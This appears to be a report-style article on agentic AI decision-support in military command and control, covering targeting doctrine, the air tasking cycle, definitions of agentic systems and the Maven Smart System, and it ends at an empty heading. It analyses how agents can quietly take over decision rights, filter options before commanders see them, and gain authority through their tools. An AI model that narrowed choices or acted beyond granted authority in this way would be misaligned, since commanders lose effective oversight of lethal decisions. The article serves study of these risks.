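# Agentic AI in military command and control, and the difficulty of certifying it for weapons decisions

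## How military staffs plan, choose targets and approve weapons

Agentic AI in military command and control is the use of AI systems to help commanders and their staffs run operations. These systems pursue a goal over many steps, choosing their own sources, tools and subtasks. Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment that carry it out. Headquarters have used computers for decades to store, sort and display information. The newer systems also search for information on their own, draft plans and propose targets. Once their output can change what a force attacks, someone has to decide whether they are fit for that use, and on what evidence. This is difficult partly because staffs have long divided the work into steps, checks and signatures, and a single piece of software may now span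 several of these.

### Command, control and the staff

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, separate command, which sets the intent and initial conditions of an operation, from control, which changes those conditions as events unfold. A general who orders a brigade to hold a river crossing until Sunday, and states what losses she will accept, is commanding. If the bridge collapses on Friday and her headquarters responds by sending engineers and moving the artillery, it is exercising control. The distinction applies regardless of who or what performs each function, including when software takes over part of either.

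Senior commanders in Western forces try to set the intent and leave much of the rest to their subordinates. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) describes this approach, "mission command", as centralised intent with decentralised execution. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives a practical reason for it: an enemy will probably be able to disrupt communications, so officers at every level must be able to make decisions when they can't reach their superiors.

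A joint force combines more than one service. Its commander has subordinate "component" commanders for land, sea and air forces. The commander's staff is divided into numbered directorates, including J-2 for intelligence, J-3 for current operations, J-4 for logistics and J-5 for longer-range plans. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commanders and the staff.

### From intent to order

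NATO's planning sequence starts with a directive from a higher authority. The commander and planners frame the problem, and the commander issues initial guidance. In mission analysis, the staff work out what the directive requires, estimate the forces they will need, and sketch a first design of the operation, covering the end state, the objectives that lead to it, and the enemy's main sources of strength. The commander then gives fuller guidance, and the staff develop courses of action, each a candidate plan for the whole task.

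The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists five tests that US Marine planners apply to a candidate plan. It must be feasible with the time, space and resources available, acceptable in its expected losses, suitable to the purpose, complete, and distinguishable from the alternatives. The last test is easy to neglect. Three versions of the same flanking attack can fill a briefing without giving the commander a real choice.

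The staff analyse the candidate courses of action, partly by wargaming, in which officers play out the enemy's likely responses, and then compare the options and their risks. The commander chooses one, and the staff develop it into a concept of operations, then a full plan, and orders that tell each unit what to do. NATO treats planning as continuous, so the staff keep revising the plan after issuing it. A US joint headquarters works on three overlapping horizons at once: future plans, future operations, and current operations, which usually means the present 24 hours.

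### From nomination to strike

A plan describes the effects a commander wants. Targeting selects what to act against to achieve those effects, such as a fuel depot that supplies an enemy air base. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into six phases, which can overlap: the commander's objectives and guidance; target development and prioritisation; analysis of capabilities; the commander's decision and the assignment of forces; mission planning and execution; and combat assessment.

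An analyst nominates the depot and opens an electronic folder on it, with its location, function, imagery and any legal concerns. When the folder holds enough information, the depot goes on a list of candidate targets. If the commander sees a high risk that analysts have misidentified the site, or that civilians also use it, the headquarters can ask the national intelligence agencies to vet it. Vetting is optional, and the agencies' answer does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the purpose of vetting is not to reduce or share the risk of the strike.

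A board then validates the target by checking that attacking the depot would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and how a force may fight. A depot that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some limit applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites belong on a separate no-strike list. The component commanders then nominate targets for a given period, and the staff merge these into one draft list in order of priority.

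Specialists choose the weapon in a step that US forces call weaponeering. They calculate which munition, and how many, will produce the desired damage, given the target's size and hardness and the height and angle of delivery. Trained and certified staff also estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property. The law forbids an attack if that expected harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding whether to strike by a "mechanistic or numeric process" alone. A target whose expected collateral damage exceeds the limits for the theatre goes up to the defense secretary or the president. A lawyer advises at each stage, but the commander decides whether to approve, amend or reject the target list.

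The assigned unit plans its mission and checks that the target is still at the location given in the target folder and still worth attacking. If it becomes apparent that the depot is no longer a lawful objective, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack. Afterwards, assessors judge the damage, how well the munition performed and any collateral harm, and recommend whether to strike again.

All of that describes deliberate targeting, which is for targets that staff know about early enough to schedule. Dynamic targeting is for targets that appear too late to schedule, or whose importance suddenly changes. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, the sequence soldiers usually mean by the "kill chain". The same general intelligence standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know such a target in less detail before they strike. One aircraft with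 both sensors and weapons can sometimes carry out every step, with much shorter coordination and approval.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

These steps take a lot of labour in air operations. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the air component issues an air tasking order every day to assign missions for a 24-hour period, and that each order takes about three days to prepare.

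| Stage | Hours before execution | Work | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | Planners turn the commander's priorities into direction for the day | Air operations directive |
| Target development | 60–36 | Components nominate targets; staff rank them | Joint integrated prioritised target list |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48–18 | Planners match targets to weapons, aircraft and crews | Master air attack plan |
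| Order production | 18–12 | Staff write out call signs, routes, frequencies and refuelling | Air tasking order, with special instructions and an airspace order |
| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | Units fly the missions; controllers adapt them | Sorties |
| Assessment | During and after | Analysts judge the results | Damage assessments for later cycles |

A new cycle starts each day, so headquarters are usually handling at least five orders at once, from one under assessment to one still at the guidance stage.

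The cycle is slow because each choice constrains others. A target calls for a certain weapon, which only some aircraft carry. Those aircraft need qualified crews, perhaps an escort and electronic jamming, and tankers to refuel all the aircraft involved. A cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets. The target list closes 36 hours before execution, and adding a target after that pulls aircraft from other missions, which forces further changes throughout the plan. A few aircraft wait on alert for dynamic targets, but too few to absorb dozens of new priorities. One of the two authors saw these delays repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when he had to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen targets that his staff had already developed.

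Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that staffs have done most of the work on the target list in spreadsheets and slides, with separate copies at different commands. If analysts move a building from the target list to the no-strike list and a planner elsewhere works from yesterday's copy, forces may attack a protected site. Anyone arguing against automating the cycle has to account for such errors in the manual process.

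### Connecting the pieces

Much of the information planners need already exists somewhere in the force. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that requires four long-range missiles. A squadron has two available pilots and two suitable jets, each able to carry two of the missiles. The squadron's own files may be the only record of whether those pilots are qualified to fire that missile, so someone has to ask the squadron.

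Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the US effort to remove such gaps by connecting sensors, headquarters and weapons across the services and allies. In principle, an army drone could then find a target for a navy munition that is closer. CJADC2 is more an aim than a product. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticizes officials for describing it as "a concept, architecture, and approach" and the services for each building their own version. Since March 2026, however, the targeting software Maven Smart System has in effect served as its backbone. Ukraine approached the same problem from the bottom up. Its Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas, and it grew one application at a time.

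Software of this sort is a decision-support system, which gathers, analyses and presents information or options to a person who makes the decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions of an AI-enabled system. It brings many kinds of data into one store. It generates insights for each user, such as which unit will run short of ammunition first. It lets users build their own displays and reports. It automates steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending a fire order once a human has approved it. It shares its store with other authorised users. It also connects directly to existing systems so that nobody has to retype coordinates.

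Older tools already did parts of this. US targeteers have long had a common target database, weaponeering programs and a system that produces the air tasking order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have warned about relying on such tools. For example, weather data may pass from machine to machine and reach someone who doesn't know its weaknesses or whether a forecaster has looked at it. That person may then make a risky targeting decision based on wrong or outdated information.

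### Language models, and who signs for a weapon

Automation in weapons is also old. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles automatically once their operators had switched that mode on. They used expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by specialists. A large language model is instead a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the model gives "north" a probability of 0.6 after "The convoy is heading", the sentence will continue with something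 else four times in ten, on average, and each later word builds on that choice. Engineers can make the software always pick the most likely token, which removes most of this variation. Even then, a small change in the wording of the prompt can alter the answer, and tiny rounding differences between runs can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely.

That complicates equipment approval, which relies on a few distinctions. Richard and colleagues define testing as generating data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions, and evaluation as judging that data against stated criteria. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. A program that estimates blast damage passes verification if it computes its formula correctly, but it fails validation if the formula assumes open ground and the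 staff will use it in cities. (Target validation, described above, is a different process.) Certification is a formal statement by a responsible authority that a given configuration meets stated requirements for a stated use. In safety-critical fields, that authority often also wants an assurance case, which is a structured argument from the evidence to the claim.

According to Richard and colleagues, the authority that decides whether to field a weapon is typically outside the organisation that tests it, and weighs the evaluation alongside operational need, cost and schedule. In the American system, a programme office commissions the weapon's development, an independent agency tests it under realistic conditions and reports the results, and military lawyers review whether forces can use it lawfully. A senior acquisition official, the milestone decision authority, has traditionally approved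 its production.

That signature covers the weapon as a type. A commander must still approve each strike, relying on staff estimates of what the weapon will do. Those estimates draw on test data, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff caution against assuming that effectiveness under one set of circumstances will carry over to another.

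## What makes a decision-support system agentic

An authority has to know what kind of system it has before it can approve it, and the label "agentic" does little to identify that. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* compares how leading technology firms and consultancies define an AI agent. All of them require some autonomy, but they disagree about what counts as autonomous and whether an agent also needs a language model, learning, memory, planning, collaboration or perception. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey seems to count a customer-service chatbot as a rudimentary agent. The Pentagon also uses the word loosely. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* offers staff a tool for building "custom AI assistants" and calls them agents in the next sentence.

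Vendors profit from confusion over what counts as agentic. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, cite a 2025 estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI actually did, and they call the rebranding of simple chatbots "agent washing". CSIS points out that a vendor may also escape scrutiny by marketing a powerful tool-using system as a simple assistant.

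### A working definition

A decision-support system is agentic when the AI chooses its own sources, tools and subtasks as it pursues a goal over many steps. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, separates agents from workflows on this basis. In a workflow, programmers write the sequence of steps in advance and a language model carries out some of them, whereas in an agent the model's output determines what happens next.

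Suppose an intelligence officer wants to know how an enemy air base gets its fuel. With a chatbot, she directs the inquiry by asking a question, reading the answer and deciding what to ask next. In a fixed workflow, a program pulls the overnight reports from three databases, has a language model summarise each one, checks the format and mails the result at six every morning. It follows the same steps each time, though the summaries vary. An agent with the same question chooses its steps based on what it finds, rather than following a sequence written beforehand. It might start with satellite images, find a railway siding, search for freight records on that line, and abandon the railway when a pipeline turns up.

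A classical optimiser, by contrast, solves a problem whose costs, resources and tasks an analyst has already fixed. To assign tanker aircraft to missions, for example, the analyst defines xᵢⱼ as 1 if tanker i refuels mission j and 0 if it doesn't, and gives each pairing a cost cᵢⱼ. The program then finds the values of x that minimise the total cost Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, while ensuring that every mission has a tanker and no tanker gives away more fuel than it carries. It may search a huge number of combinations, but it can't revise the costs, request a tanker from another base or drop a mission that isn't worth flying.

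An agent can use such a program as a tool. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a system in which a language model examines a draft planning problem, written in a formal language, and picks which specialised agent should work on it next. A conventional planning program then solves the finished version. The program is still rigorous, but it solves the problem as the agents wrote it. If they leave out an airfield's closure, it may return a logically valid plan that uses the airfield.

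Under US policy, a weapon system counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. An agentic decision-support system only makes proposals to a person. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* makes this distinction for the department's own agents, which are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options but not select or strike targets autonomously. A system's freedom to plan is separate from its freedom to fire. A Patriot battery in automatic mode engages missiles by fixed rules without any planning, and a planning agent can work for weeks with no connection to a weapon.

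### A matter of degree

There is no sharp boundary between agentic systems and other systems, since even a chatbot that runs a web search before it answers has chosen a source. Rickli and Knappe treat agency as a spectrum with four components, which are how complex the system's environment is, how complex its goal is, how independently it works, and how well it adapts. AlphaGo, which beat human champions at the board game Go, played without help but had one goal in a small and perfectly regular environment. A system that plans a campaign against an enemy who moves and deceives would rate much higher. Richard and colleagues also treat agency as a continuum. Their criteria, which build on a 1995 definition by Wooldridge and Jennings, include taking the initiative towards an objective when the operator hasn't specified how to reach it.

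A system's agency, or how freely it works, is separate from its authority, or what its output can trigger. A research agent with great latitude may produce only a memo, while a ten-line script may launch an interceptor. A buyer needs to know both, but the word "agentic" describes only agency. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a set of proposals from a company that sells military agents, suggests grading authority as "advise, recommend, orchestrate" according to the function, the level of command and the consequences.

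### The planning agent and its parts

Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical planning agent for an operational-level headquarters. It receives a campaign objective, such as isolating an enemy garrison in a port within three weeks, and develops courses of action over a long planning cycle. It delegates work to three subagents, which model supply, strike options and intelligence collection. It keeps its planning history between sessions and updates its options when the situation changes, without being asked.

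The planners give the agent this objective through the operator interface, where they also see its recommendations, follow its progress and can override it. The interface can be a chat window or something else, such as a map. Airbus, the European aerospace company, is developing a framework for about 90 specialised military agents and wants to show users a map with the relevant data. Officers can check only what the display shows, so its design affects supervision as well as convenience.

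The orchestrator is the control loop behind the interface that splits up the task and combines the results. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes a typical loop. The orchestrator proposes a milestone, such as finding every route by which supplies reach the port. It breaks the milestone into subtasks, records which ones depend on others, and assigns each to a subagent based on its abilities, cost and tools. Independent subtasks run in parallel. The orchestrator then combines the results and either proposes another milestone or stops.

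The model does the interpreting and reasoning at each turn of this loop. A language model produces only text, but some of that text can follow a format that the surrounding software recognises as a request, for example to search a database for bridges within 50 kilometres of the port. The software runs the search and adds the result to what the model receives next. *AOrchestra* (2026) writes the process as

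sₜ₊₁ = δ(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

where sₜ is the state of the system at step t, including its history so far, aₜ is the action it takes, oₜ is what comes back, and δ is the rule that folds the result into the next state. An action can be a direct use of a tool, a delegation to a subagent, or the decision to finish. The full run of states, actions and observations is the agent's trajectory. If the database lists a ruined bridge as intact, that mistake enters the state and can affect any later step.

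The software also handles memory, because the model retains nothing between calls. Richard and colleagues count as memory the working context of one session, the records kept between sessions, and the document collections the agent can search. After two weeks of planning, the records will probably be too long to give the model in full, so a retrieval rule selects the ones that seem relevant. An officer reading the plan may not know which records the rule left out.

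Tools are the functions the agent can call, including sensors, databases, simulations and other command systems. Some only read data, while others can change something outside the agent, such as a drone's flight schedule. According to Richard and colleagues, a system exercises whatever authority its tools enable, whether or not a commander explicitly granted that authority. Withholding the tool that sends orders is therefore a stronger safeguard than instructing the system to "advise only".

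Subagents are additional instances of a model, each with its own instructions and often its own tools. The orchestrator sends the strike subagent a request in ordinary language and gets a report back, much as it would get results from a database. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, lists similar parts for agents in general: a language model, external tools and data, memory and planning workflows. The planning agent is military mostly because of what its tools connect to.

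### The same task with a chatbot and with an agent

The table shows the port operation from objective to decision. In the chatbot version, the staff use an ordinary chatbot that has no link to military databases and keeps nothing from earlier sessions.

| Step | Staff with a chatbot | Staff with the planning agent | Choice that moves to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break down the objective | A planner lists the questions to answer and puts some to the chatbot | The orchestrator sets milestones and subtasks | What the problem consists of |
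| Gather information | Officers find reports and paste in extracts | The agent queries databases until it has enough | Which sources to use, and when to stop looking |
| Divide the work | The planner calls the supply, targeting and intelligence staffs | The orchestrator instructs three subagents | Whom to ask, and what to tell them |
| Make the estimates | Specialists do the work and may use the chatbot to draft text | Subagents model supply, strikes and collection | Which assumptions and methods to use |
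| Reconcile the results | The specialists meet and argue | The orchestrator merges three reports | Which conflicts matter, and which estimate gives way |
| Narrow the options | The staff drop weak courses of action | The agent presents a shortlist | What the commander never sees |
| Resume the next day | Officers brief the chatbot again from their notes | The agent retrieves its own records | What to carry forward |
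| React to news | An officer notices that a ferry has moved and reopens the plan | The agent detects the change and revises the options | When to replan, and what comes first |
| Decide | The commander chooses | The commander chooses | None, formally |

Some of these transfers may well be improvements. Officers also miss reports, and they may have to reconcile the estimates at two in the morning. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes agents taking over the "first pass" from people, who then set intent, apply judgment and own the risk. It is a sales document, but its description fits the table. The difficulty is that the commander applies that judgment to material that has already gone through eight rounds of selection.

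### Seven properties

Richard and colleagues identify seven properties that distinguish agentic systems, each of which also strains some assumption of ordinary testing.

*Persistent memory* lets the planning agent build on earlier sessions and continue its work across shift changes. For example, the collection subagent might report on Monday that there is no traffic on the coast road, and the orchestrator might infer that the enemy has stopped using it. If the memory stores both statements without marking the second as an inference, the officers who come on duty on Thursday can't tell from the record that nobody observed it.

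An agent with *flexible objectives* reorders its priorities as circumstances change. If a storm stops the ferries, it moves the coast road to the top of the list, as the commander would want. But misinterpreting "isolate the garrison" as "destroy the garrison's vehicles" could lead it to make the same change. An officer who sees only the new list can't tell why the agent changed it.

*Expanding integration* means that the agent can gain access to more databases, platforms, tools and subagents after approval. For example, an ally may connect its ship-tracking feed, or engineers may add a subagent for electronic warfare. Such additions give the system more information and capabilities even if the model is unchanged.

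The agent also has an *open-ended range of actions*, which no designer could list in full. Richard and colleagues give the example of two reassignments that a resource-management agent might propose. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. In a database, both are changes to a unit's task, and their form doesn't show that the second could lose the battle.

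*Self-directed information seeking* adds a circularity, because the agent identifies the gaps in its own picture and then picks the sources to fill them. If it never considers the fishing harbour north of the port, it will not flag the harbour as a gap and may report full coverage of the supply routes.

*Variation that accumulates over steps* comes from the randomness in how language models pick words. Suppose two runs that have matched so far have a 95% chance of matching at the next step. The chance that they still match is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, after 20 steps and about 5% after 60. Many of the differences will be harmless, and different paths can lead to equally good plans. Still, two staffs who enter the same objective and data can receive different options even if neither makes a mistake.

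The last property is *delegation*. Subagents pass on their results in ordinary language, which the next agent has to interpret. The strike subagent may write that the rail bridge should be down by day five, and the supply subagent may then plan as if that were certain. The three subagents can also each do sound work while assuming different force positions or timetables. Staff officers used to catch some of these conflicts when they compared notes. Now the orchestrator compares the results, and the check the officers provided is lost unless someone designs a replacement.

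### Who decides, who talks to whom, who knows what

These transfers can happen without any order recording them. *Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) provides a way to describe them. It places every approach to C2 along three dimensions: the allocation of decision rights, the patterns of interaction, and the distribution of information. Decision rights belong to the people or organisations whom others accept as authoritative on a given choice. That acceptance may rest on law, regulation, role, merit, force of personality or simply practice.

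Since practice alone can allocate decision rights, the real allocation can drift away from the official one. Alberts and Hayes use the example of an ambush. Under the doctrine of most modern forces, the commander on the spot reacts at once, without consulting headquarters, and reports afterwards. If the reaction takes the unit outside the existing plan, the distribution of decision rights has changed.

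The planning agent shifts a headquarters along all three dimensions. By choosing which reports to read, it determines what information the commander reasons from, and so takes over part of a decision. Its orchestrator carries messages that the supply and intelligence staffs once exchanged directly. Its memory holds context that the officers on duty may never have seen. Richard and colleagues observe that such shifts often happen without the organisation explicitly deciding on them. The ambushed commander knows she has departed from the plan and tells her superiors, but when an agent drops a fourth course of action before anyone has seen it, perhaps nobody knows there is anything to report.

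Junior officers have always filtered what generals see, and generals have sometimes suffered for it. But a junior officer holds a post to which someone appointed her, and the general can ask her what she left out and why. Software can't hold a decision right on Alberts and Hayes's definition, because it is neither a person nor an organisation. Some of the influence goes to the engineers who chose which databases the agent can reach and how it ranks what it finds, though few headquarters would list them among their decision-makers. CSIS counts such choices, along with interface design and staff training, among the things that shape a system's recommendations.

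### Two borderline cases

CSIS proposes classifying a system partly by where it sits in the workflow and what it can initiate without approval. These criteria help classify tools near the edge of the definition.

A tool that only writes summaries meets the definition of agentic decision support if it chooses what to search for, follows leads and stops when it judges the picture complete. If programmers have fixed the feeds it reads, it is a workflow. Even the agentic version has a narrow goal and little authority, and its makers could fairly call it a reading aid because it proposes no targets and drafts no plans. But its summary can still affect a strike decision. For example, leaving out a report of families sheltering beside a fuel depot can change the commander's view of the target. The case for calling the tool agentic is stronger if it can also send sensors to collect more information.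 Airbus's planned agents include one that triggers drones or satellites to do this, so its searches would also move military equipment.

A tool that drafts an order and places it in a queue for release is agentic if it chose the unit, the target and the time itself in pursuit of a broader objective. If an officer chose them and the software only fills in the form, it is automating paperwork, however dangerous the order. An agentic tool is still decision support if nothing leaves the queue until an officer reads the order and releases it, because a person then makes the decision, at least formally. If orders go out at a set time unless someone objects, the software has the authority to act and the officer has only a veto. A programmer can turn the first arrangement into the second by changing one default setting.

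## What armed forces have proposed and fielded

Most of the AI that armed forces are known to use in operations is closer to a fixed workflow than to the planning agent described above. The US military has one very large decision-support system in wartime use, the Maven Smart System, and has begun adding agents to it. Agents that help plan campaigns are still in trials, and some of the most ambitious projects have produced only a memo and a set of deadlines so far. Officials and vendors who want agents to do more of the work argue mainly that staffs are too slow without them.

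### The argument from speed

In 2024, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, issued a tender for planning software. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), DIU said planners must absorb information from many sources, weigh several courses of action and write detailed orders, often with little time. It wanted faster planning that kept "rigor and human judgment".

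Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, make a bolder case on behalf of Scale AI, which sells these systems. They argue that American planning has not fundamentally changed since Napoleon codified the general staff in 1803. By their account, operational plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed, while a war with China might not allow even two days. They compare a force with agents to a chess player who makes three moves for each of the opponent's. They promise thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan, a figure that rises to millions in the Scale AI white paper their article introduces.

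The two-year figure refers to standing plans. A staff at war already produces a new air tasking order every day, on a three-day cycle, so agents could save only hours or days there. The chess comparison also leaves out the main difficulty, which is that a headquarters can't see the whole board as chess players can. It works from reports that may be old or wrong, and simulating a battle a thousand times doesn't correct a mistake about where the enemy is.

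The volume of targets is a better argument. Brigadier General Steven Carpenter, who commands the US Army's 56th Theater Fires Command in Europe, told a conference in December 2026 that the army would have to handle 1,500 targets a day in a war with Russia, more than any hall full of analysts could manage (reported in DeCamp 2026, *US Army Building "Autonomous Kill Webs" On Russia's Doorstep*). This argument holds even if the enemy is slow.

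At 1,500 targets a day, a new one comes up every 58 seconds. Twenty people working twelve-hour shifts on nothing else could give each target less than ten minutes of one person's time to confirm what it is, choose a weapon, estimate harm to civilians and get legal advice. A force could hire more people to check the software's work, but it would lose some of the saving that justified the software. Tadross and Jonker would rather move commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they set intent and direct the machine's logic. They call manual review of every piece of data a "fatal bottleneck". Some of that review is presumably wasted effort, but officers also find mistakes through it.

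Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing on the air tasking cycle, see missing data as a bigger obstacle than missing software. An agent can't find a qualified pilot if the qualification is recorded only in a squadron's own files. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled in an interview quoted in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that before such tools, staff spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Taken literally, those figures mean that instant access to the data would make the work about 33 times faster, while instant analysis would save only 3 per cent of the time. Agents can do some of the collecting, but only from sources that someone has already connected.

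The Pentagon has not finished connecting its systems under CJADC2. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the effort and wasn't tracking progress towards concrete goals. According to CSIS, the auditors also found that the services were duplicating each other's work and had restrictive rules on sharing data.

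Some officers want agents to do more than speed up staff work. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, an essay by a serviceman who runs dozens of agents as a hobby, proposes making agents subordinates of commanders, qualifying them on real missions and letting them act on the commander's intent when communications fail. The essay concedes that giving an agent an order does not make it accountable, as it would a soldier, so the commander would have to bear all of the risk. It also cites a result that complicates qualification, in which one Anthropic model completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a task that takes a person ten seconds.

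### How Maven spread

Project Maven began in 2017 with an effort to have computer-vision models flag objects in drone video. Analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching the video for small anomalies, according to *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analytics company Palantir replaced it. Even with better detection, analysts had to transfer the results between slides and up to eight disconnected screens, so the team began building software for the analysts' whole workflow.

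The resulting Maven Smart System puts drone and satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. A vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target. If the user accepts the target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

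Engineers wrote that sequence in advance and the user clicks through it, so it is a workflow, though it uses a great deal of AI. Palantir has since added language models. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS said the models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. Another feature, Maven Agent Studio, gives users interactive assistants with their own information and tools. "Maven" may therefore mean a map, a target workflow or an agent, and an authority asked to approve it needs to know which.

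Maven was used in operations well before the war with Iran. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) lists the airlift from Kabul in 2021 and the supply of target coordinates to Ukrainian forces in 2022. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, initially for five of its combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later it raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

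The number of users has grown fast, though not quite as fast as the supplier, Palantir, suggests. The company claims that the number has doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, the 20,000 users reported in May 2025 would have grown to about 80,000 by May 2026, when Stanley put the figure at "over 50 thousand".

The best-known claim for Maven is that 20 people did work that once took 2,000. It comes from an assessment of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. The corps matched the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell many regard as the most efficient in American history. An exercise lacks much of what slows a real headquarters, including an enemy who jams its links and hides from its sensors. The two figures also may not be comparable, because the 20 people were in the corps's targeting cell, while the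 2,000 were staff from whom the earlier cell "benefitted". But even if the true ratio were a tenth of the one claimed, the saving in staff would be large.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. DefenseScoop reported in *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) that Feinberg also asked for a plan to speed up CJADC2, which might give Maven a permanent home in a new programme office. Emelia Probasco of CSET told the outlet that the new status would push the services to organise training and maintenance, but she attributed Maven's rapid growth to how little structure it had and wondered whether formal status would stifle it.

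A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that programme status could gradually turn Maven from a system that shares information and proposes targets for people to review into a platform that armed forces use to do the targeting itself. The official considered these uses fundamentally different, and also thought that making Maven the central platform would lock the Pentagon into Palantir's product for a decade. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Feinberg's memo promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" but also let the research directorate adjust the timetable of any task that would disrupt delivery to the forces.

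By September 2026, Maven also supported logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). A licence that took effect on 1 October opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). In November, the Coast Guard added Maven to its modernisation plans (Harper, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, 2026).

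### Maven in the war with Iran

American officials have released more figures about Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, than about any earlier use of Maven. The figures are more consistent about the scale of the bombing than about what the software did. CSIS credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to a War on the Rocks analysis quoted by DeCamp, Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Maven, to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the same period. Tom's Hardware reports the number as targets processed. A staff can rank a thousand sites without striking them all, and it may have developed many of them long before the war.

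The comparisons with earlier wars also conflict. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day ten times what was possible before Maven, which implies a previous limit of about 100. The War on the Rocks analysis describes a tempo more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq war. If tempo there is also measured in targets per day, the earlier figure would be a little under 500.

Defence officials credit Maven with more than 2,000 targets identified and bombed in the first 96 hours, and Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000. He also said that they had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and, elsewhere in the same statement, that Central Command now synchronised its targeting in hours instead of weeks. The two claims probably refer to different parts of the process, since a ranking algorithm can finish in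 seconds while people still take hours to agree on a day's targets. Stanley gave no figures for misidentified targets, cancelled strikes or civilian deaths. His numbers show that the system could support a large campaign, but not whether its proposals were right.

They also don't show how much of the targeting was done by agents. A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's public demonstration of Maven had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language functions when the war began, but the Pentagon has since barred the company's products in a dispute over limits on their use.

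The most detailed account of agents in the campaign concerns transport. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, put data scientists on its operations floor and told them to produce a working tool within 24 hours of hearing about a problem. The command's data chief, Ryan Samuelson, told Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, that the data scientists built about 33 applications in two weeks. One read incoming State Department cables and summarised those that might affect bases or overflight. Another summarised the last day's movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that Samuelson said used to take four or five people several hours.

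The team also used a Palantir product inside Maven to orchestrate agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. When Spain blocked access early in the operation, the command used agents to assess airfields. About half of the early tools are still in use. These figures all come from Samuelson, and no one has confirmed them independently. A tool whose first version is ready within a day of the request can be very useful in a crisis, but there is little time to test it before someone relies on it.

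### The January 2026 strategy

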